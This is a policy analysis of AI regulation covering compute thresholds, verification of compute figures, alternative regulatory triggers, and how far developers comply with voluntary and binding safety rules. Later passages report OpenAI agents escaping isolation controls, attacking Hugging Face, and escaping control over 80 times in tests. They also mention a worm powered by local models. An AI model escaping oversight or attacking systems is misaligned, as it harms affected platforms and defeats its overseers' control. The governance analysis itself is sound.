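Suppose a dangerous ability first appeared in December 2024 in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reproduce it two years later.

| Source of the estimate | Fall per year | Compute needed in December 2026 |
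|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 models | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | About 60 times | 3 × 10^22 |

At the slowest of these rates, developers would now be able to train a model with the ability using less compute than the American threshold, but not less than the EU's. At 6 or 10 times a year, such a model could be well below both. At MIRI's rate, it would even fall below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

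Some of the progress measured in the higher figures comes from distillation, and the estimates leave out the parent model's compute. This makes the figures misleading as a measure of scientific progress, but they are about right as a guide to how fast a legal threshold goes out of date, because the Commission leaves that compute out too.

Second, some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper estimates that two changes of this kind could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, small developers benefit less from new methods than the leading companies do, and abilities will spread to small models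 more slowly than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated from there to 10^23.

Even the cautious estimates imply that a threshold meant to catch a particular ability has to come down over time. But Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 25 over two years. Over two years, a threshold that stood at 10^26 in December 2024 would have had to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 to stay equally close to the largest training runs, but fall to 1.4 × 10^25 or lower to keep catching the same abilities. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 180.

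Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, it should fall as developing that ability takes less compute, because the ability remains just as dangerous. If it is meant to warn regulators about new abilities, it should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. The EU can move its threshold in either direction, while the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

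I think raising the threshold is more workable for a rule based on compute alone. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and a threshold that kept falling would soon cover far more models than any agency could examine. But a rising threshold gives regulators only a short warning. In October 2026, Epoch's *Leading AI companies* reported that the best model with openly published weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A regulator that learns of a new hacking ability from a frontier developer may have about half a year before anyone can download a model that has it.

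### What training compute leaves out

The most important omission is the computation used when a model runs. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and using more computation on a hard question often produces a better answer. OpenAI released the first well-known models of this kind in September 2024, after legislators had settled the EU threshold and President Biden had signed the order that introduced the American one. *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models with roughly ten times the training compute. Some of this gain comes from extra training, which counts towards the EU threshold, but the computation used for each answer does not count.

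Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging approach, and finds that none imposes duties based on the computation a model uses when it answers. The paper suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that does more computation when it answers. This hundredfold difference is an illustration, not a measurement.

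Adding the computation used to run a model to its training total would not work. A popular chatbot that answers millions of easy questions would pass any threshold, while a model that ran for a week on one dangerous problem might not. The total would also keep rising after release, so a developer could not know in advance whether its model would be covered.

Ansari instead examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use models, and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already have in production. None of them would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. They are also much less effective when people run open models on their own computers. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training does.

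Distillation is another gap in compute thresholds, but legislators can cover distilled models without counting the parent model's compute. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath.

The general thresholds fail more clearly with specialised biological models, which they miss completely. Epoch searched for biological models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. ESM3, a model that can design proteins, used about 10^24 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model under the AI Act. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, which its guidelines make difficult.

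A separate, lower threshold for biological models is a simpler solution. The 2023 US order had one at 10^23 operations, which ESM3 would have exceeded. A Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI, in effect since January 2025, still has one. It prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the data is mainly biological sequences. California's SB 53 has no biological threshold. Such a low threshold also covers university laboratories, so its duties would have to be light.

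Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. A threshold applies equally to two models trained with the same compute, even if a hundred million people rely on one and nobody has downloaded the other. This omission matters a lot for risks that grow with use, such as a flaw that affects every hospital running the same model, but little for the risk that one person will use a model to build a weapon.

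### Is a rough filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made many of these criticisms in 2024. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari summarises her argument that thresholds are shortsighted because they ignore computation at the time of use and assume a stable relationship between compute and risk. Hooker wrote shortly before the first reasoning models came out, and she has largely been proved right about computation at the time of use. Her second criticism has held up in part. Compute is now a worse guide to differences among leading models, but developers still spend heavily on larger training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if more compute no longer improved their models.

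Bommasani and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in California's 2025 expert report. They advised against using training compute alone, and thought that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as an easily applied first filter. Anthropic took a similar view when it endorsed SB 53, calling 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warning that it might not cover some powerful models.

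Defenders of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, accept most of this, since they want compute to serve only as a first filter. They argue that the closer examination that follows can correct the filter's mistakes.

This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. A developer whose weak model exceeds the threshold has to file some documents and perhaps argue for an exemption. The reply is much weaker when dangerous models fall below the threshold, because nobody examines them and so nobody discovers the mistake. A first filter should therefore catch too many models rather than too few, or the law should have another way to reach the ones it misses. The EU can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but California cannot do so below 10^26, so California's law depends more on having chosen the right number.

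The reply also depends on the assumption that passing the threshold leads mainly to scrutiny. That is mostly true under the American state laws. But the EU requires developers to test a model, secure it and reduce its risks as soon as it passes the threshold, so catching a harmless model by mistake puts a greater burden on its developer there.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers might respond to compute thresholds by choosing designs that need less compute, or by stopping training early and releasing a worse model. That is possible near a threshold, but the cost of paperwork is a weak reason for a company to weaken a model it is spending hundreds of millions of dollars on.

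### Who checks the developer's figure?

The developer usually calculates its own training compute and decides whether the law applies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical way to verify these figures. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier failure of self-assessment in New York, where AI rules let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Widespread "null compliance" followed, meaning that few companies published anything and outsiders could not tell which of them should have.

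Frontier AI is an easier case because OpenAI and Google are widely known to train very large models. The doubtful cases are companies close to a threshold and models that a developer keeps for internal use.

Several kinds of record could help a regulator check a figure.

| Evidence | What it could confirm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long | Each provider sees only its own customers, and some developers own their chips |
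| A register of large clusters | Who has enough hardware to pass a threshold | Does not show what the hardware is doing |
| Electricity use | That a site is running a very large computing load | Cannot alone distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| An audit of the developer | Whether the training logs, chip-hours, model size and amount of data agree | Requires legal access and skilled auditors |

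A register would be most useful for ruling companies out. At 40% of peak speed, a company with 5,000 H100 chips would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. A regulator could safely leave most such companies alone and concentrate on the few with much larger clusters.

An audit is the best way to check a reported compute figure near the threshold. The auditor can estimate compute both from the model's size and training data and from the hardware records. If the two estimates differ by much more than the 30% error that the Commission allows, the developer should have to explain why. Outside researchers' estimates are typically off by a factor of two, so they could expose only large misstatements.

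Automatic detection also works under good conditions. Ansari reports that software trained on data-centre records recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to hide their training, and its accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers. The more sites a training run uses, the less any one provider can tell about its total size. Regulators would need providers to share records, which raises questions of privacy and commercial secrecy.

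Chips that securely count their own operations would largely avoid this problem. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough were in use. To enforce current laws, regulators will have to rely on documents, inspections and penalties for false statements, as tax authorities do.

### What could replace or supplement compute?

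Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a rule's purpose, then asking when regulators can know a quantity, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Each of the main alternatives to compute has a serious weakness on those tests.

| Measure | When it is known | Cost of measuring | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low | Misses efficient, distilled and specialised models |
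| Capability tests | During or after training | High | Misses abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Number of users | After release | Low for hosted models, high for open ones | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
| Company revenue | Every year | Very low | Misses well-funded companies with few sales |
| Spending on AI research and development | Every year, with plans known earlier | Fairly low, once the law defines what counts | Misses dangerous models that are cheap to build |

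**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what legislators care about. The California report compares them to the lead limit for toys, which regulators enforce by testing the product itself. A laboratory can measure lead the same way every time, but there is no comparably settled test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Even general ability is hard to reduce to one number, because the most advanced model can differ by subject. In September 2026, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its overall and mathematics indexes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

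Testing also comes too late for duties that have to begin before training, such as protecting the model from theft.

The number of users is a suitable trigger for rules about large-scale disruption or discrimination, where harm grows with use, but a bad one for rules on weapons. Even the developer of an open model may not know how many people are using it.

**Regulating the company** instead of the model avoids several problems with compute. Regulators would no longer need to decide whether an experiment counts towards one model or another, or whether a small model learned from a large one. A company that spends billions on AI would have duties on security, incident reporting and whistleblowers even if its newest model used less compute than its last. This happened with GPT-5, though OpenAI was plainly a frontier developer throughout. A spending test would also include research experiments,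 which use a great deal of compute but mostly don't count towards a model's total.

Revenue and staff numbers are weaker tests because they can miss small developers and include large firms that are only trying out AI. Spending on AI development is a better test because it leaves out those large firms and misses fewer small developers. But regulators can't use a company-level test to identify which of a developer's models need a closer look, and such a test would miss a small laboratory with an unusually dangerous biological model.

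Combining measures can correct some of these errors, but the effect depends on whether a developer must meet every test or only one. SB 53 requires both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue before its main duties apply, and the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers also add spending tests. Each added condition exempts more companies but also misses more of the dangerous models. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a model can come under the systemic-risk rules either through its compute or through a designation based on its abilities or reach.

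Three hypothetical developers show how the measures differ. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI releases a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that can find serious software flaws. The model falls below both compute thresholds, but a spending test would cover the company. A bank trains a mediocre model for its own staff with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's compute threshold would cover the bank, if the EU's rules apply to it at all, but a capability test could exempt it. A university group trains a protein model with 10^24 FLOP. Of the measures in the table, only a capability test would cover this model, unless the law also had a lower compute threshold for biological models.

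The best arrangement would probably use spending to decide which companies have permanent duties, compute to give early notice of large training runs, and capability tests to decide which models need the strictest safeguards. It would also need the lower biological threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn caution that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty for developers. A company can calculate its own spending and compute, so most of the uncertainty would come from the capability tests. Governments could reduce it by publishing their tests, but running the tests would also require enough skilled staff, and CAISI's budget of around $10 million would not pay for many of them.

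## Do developers follow voluntary rules, and do binding ones change what they do?

Companies have kept some of their voluntary promises on AI safety, but there is no public sign that they acted on others. Binding rules have produced new documents since late 2025, but it is much less clear that they have made anyone more careful. California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models for only four.

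### The White House commitments

Fifteen companies made eight promises to the Biden White House in 2023, on matters such as testing models, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Apple made the same promises in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

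The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
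| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The score for labelling is inflated because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies that make them averaged 84%. The paper gives the score for weight security as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has no points in the text but full marks in the chart. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for weight security.

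A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security from public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

Some of the promises were also too vague to score reliably. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it a point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the promises. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but they also had a marketing reason to report it.

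### The Seoul commitments

Twenty companies signed a second set of promises, first announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

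The non-profit SaferAI graded the other twelve. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was not due to a lack of known methods. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and almost none had a process for finding kinds of risk not listed in advance.

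This 18% is not comparable with the 53% for the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues looked for any evidence of a promised step, while SaferAI measured how close a document came to the practice of industries with decades of experience. SaferAI also graded only what the frameworks contain, so a company could score well with a detailed framework that it ignored, or badly with a short one even if its staff were careful. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

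There is some direct evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Cases like this are hard to turn into a compliance rate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that many commitments are so open to interpretation that a reviewer would first have to translate them into specific controls. A commitment to "maintain appropriate security," for example, is much harder to check than one to "test every model for cyber risks before release."

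### SB 53's first eleven months

SB 53 made some of these promises enforceable by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

OpenAI's framework has already led to a dispute. It commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and assigning each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleges at least three violations of SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI is "confident" it complies.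 The company assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that policy has no assessment for loss of control.

The allegation looks fairly strong, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. OpenAI could answer that the older assessments cover some of the same risks, such as cyberattacks, but that answer would not address loss of control. No court has ruled on the question. If a court found one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

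The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face was a harder test, and SB 53 did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The law had been in force for more than six months by then.

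When California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, he relied on laws older than SB 53. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance provisions. It seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations by one defendant to equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the older provisions also let the state ask a court to order OpenAI to change its practices.

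No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known so far. The number of incidents developers have reported to the state is unknown, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The two main disputes began in roughly that way, one after a watchdog read public documents and the other after an attack.

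### The EU's model duties

There is even less evidence from Europe. The best sign of how many companies comply comes from August 2026, when the AI Office wrote about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored its informal questions. The duties had begun a year earlier, so compliance had clearly been patchy. But nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many companies the duties cover.

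Outsiders also see less of what companies do in Europe. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) notes that SB 53 requires public reports, whereas the AI Act mostly requires disclosure to regulators. Studies like SaferAI's would miss a thorough safety report filed only with the AI Office. The Commission has not publicly fined a provider, and older models do not have to comply until August 2027.

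### Which rule deserves the credit?

A developer that publishes a better safety report in 2026 may be responding to rules in California or the EU. It may also be trying to reassure a bank that is buying its model or investors who worry about lawsuits, or it may be copying a rival. Usually several of these are true at once, and the company has little reason to say which mattered most.

Nolan and Forlini describe OpenAI's framework as the document that California's SB 53 requires, but its four kinds of risk are the same four that signatories to the EU's code of practice must examine. One of them, harmful manipulation, is not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. So the EU code probably shaped the framework, even though it looks like evidence of the California law's effect.

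The overlap has grown since the Hugging Face attack. By early October, OpenAI faced a Californian subpoena and, reportedly, a Federal Trade Commission investigation, while companies were starting to adopt the Trump administration's self-regulatory framework (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). If OpenAI now monitors its tests more closely, as it has promised, it will be impossible to tell which of these pressures caused the change, or whether embarrassment over the attack did.

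Lawmakers also tend to require what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the stricter state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. High compliance with such a law is little evidence that it changed what developers do. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer that already put the required information in its system cards would meet SB 53's transparency requirement without writing anything new.

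The most useful evidence will come from duties that only one jurisdiction imposes and that bring a company no commercial benefit. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, are a good example. If auditors find that companies have been ignoring their frameworks, and the companies then start following them, the audits will be the most likely cause.

### Do standards adapt faster than law?

A company can revise its own policy without asking a committee or a legislature, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced the May 2025 version of its main safety policy. The EU's code of practice, which is also voluntary, took about ten months to draft.

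Formal standards are much slower than legislation. The EU's first AI Act standard took more than three years from request to citation, while legislators took eight months to pass an amendment postponing the duties that the standard was meant to support. NIST was still revising its voluntary AI framework in August 2026, thirteen months after the White House told it to. By contrast, SB 53 became law a year after the veto of its predecessor.

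California also reacted fairly quickly to the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, his office announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An order to write rules does not yet impose a duty on developers, so this is evidence only that California started quickly.

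Companies can also use their flexibility to weaken a promise. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. SaferAI found other commitments that had become weaker without a clear explanation. A policy that adapts quickly is therefore not necessarily safer. Overall, the claim is true of company policies and codes but mostly false of consensus standards.

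### Do standards draw on better technical knowledge?

The argument for this claim is that developers know the most about their own models, which is also why SB 53 lets them design their own risk management. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, accepts that reasoning. But several of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in how the law is implemented, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

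But a developer can know a model well without managing its risks well. SaferAI found companies' plans for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and often little more than research ideas. Seven months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them.

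SaferAI's results also suggest that outside knowledge would help more with risk governance than with risk analysis. The best practices in its sample would score 75% for risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% for risk analysis. Companies can borrow good governance from banks or airlines, though most haven't. Nobody yet has a settled method for estimating the chance that a model escapes control, so neither a standards committee nor a legislature can prescribe one. Bommasani and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that the industry had not agreed on norms for transparency.

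The claim is strongest for testing methods, which developers and specialist evaluators understand better than legislators do. It is weak for oversight and for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because companies have no special expertise in these areas and have a stake in the answer.

### Do statutes produce disclosure that promises do not?

Companies' uneven follow-through on the Seoul commitments makes a good case for statutes. Eighteen months after the summit, eight of twenty companies had not published a framework, and they faced no penalty. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that failed to publish one would break the law. Anthropic published its compliance framework weeks before SB 53 took effect, and probably would not have produced it without the law.

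A new document does not always contain new information, though. SaferAI graded Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. OpenAI's framework did add a public commitment to assess loss of control, but the Midas Project alleges that no assessment followed. Even so, SB 53 made a missing assessment a possible legal violation, which gives a watchdog much more influence than a broken voluntary promise would.

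The most striking disclosure came from a state investigation, not from a voluntary promise or SB 53's reporting rules. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped control more than 80 times during tests, although the company had made only 27 of these cases public (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). If that is right, it supports the claim that legal power produces disclosure, but suggests that the power to question companies matters more than a duty to publish. The AI Act gives the AI Office that power, while California used its general powers to investigate businesses.

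### Do statutes burden small firms and slow releases?

People who argue that binding rules are a heavy burden usually cite forecasts about the AI Act's high-risk rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, then warned that a small company could pay up to €400,000, close to the sum of the study's highest figures. CEPS researchers objected that many companies already have such a system and that most AI products are not high-risk.

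A small company with no quality system would face a real expense and would have fewer sales to spread it over than a large one. But the highest figure is for an unlucky company rather than a typical one, and these estimates predate the final act. They also don't cover the cost of testing a frontier model.

For American reporting duties, the best available figure is still BIS's estimate for its abandoned 2024 rule, about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. At $200 an hour, that is about $67,000 per company, or roughly 0.1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler give for a training run of 10^26 operations. BIS wanted the rule, so it had reason to choose a low number, but the true cost could be ten times higher and still be small for these companies. SB 53's duties are broader, and no company appears to have published the cost of complying with them.

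SB 53 deliberately exempts small firms from most of its duties. This leaves some risks uncovered, because small or open models can be dangerous too. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The EU's lower threshold and more demanding duties are more likely to burden a start-up, but only one that can afford a training run costing millions.

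There is little sign that SB 53 has slowed releases. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, while the law applied. It might have released them slightly sooner without the law, but federal officials, not SB 53, caused the known interruptions of 2026, to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Europe provides a better example of delay. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. But Meta's main dispute was over training on Europeans' personal data, which data protection law governs, and the AI Act's duties for such models would not apply for another year.
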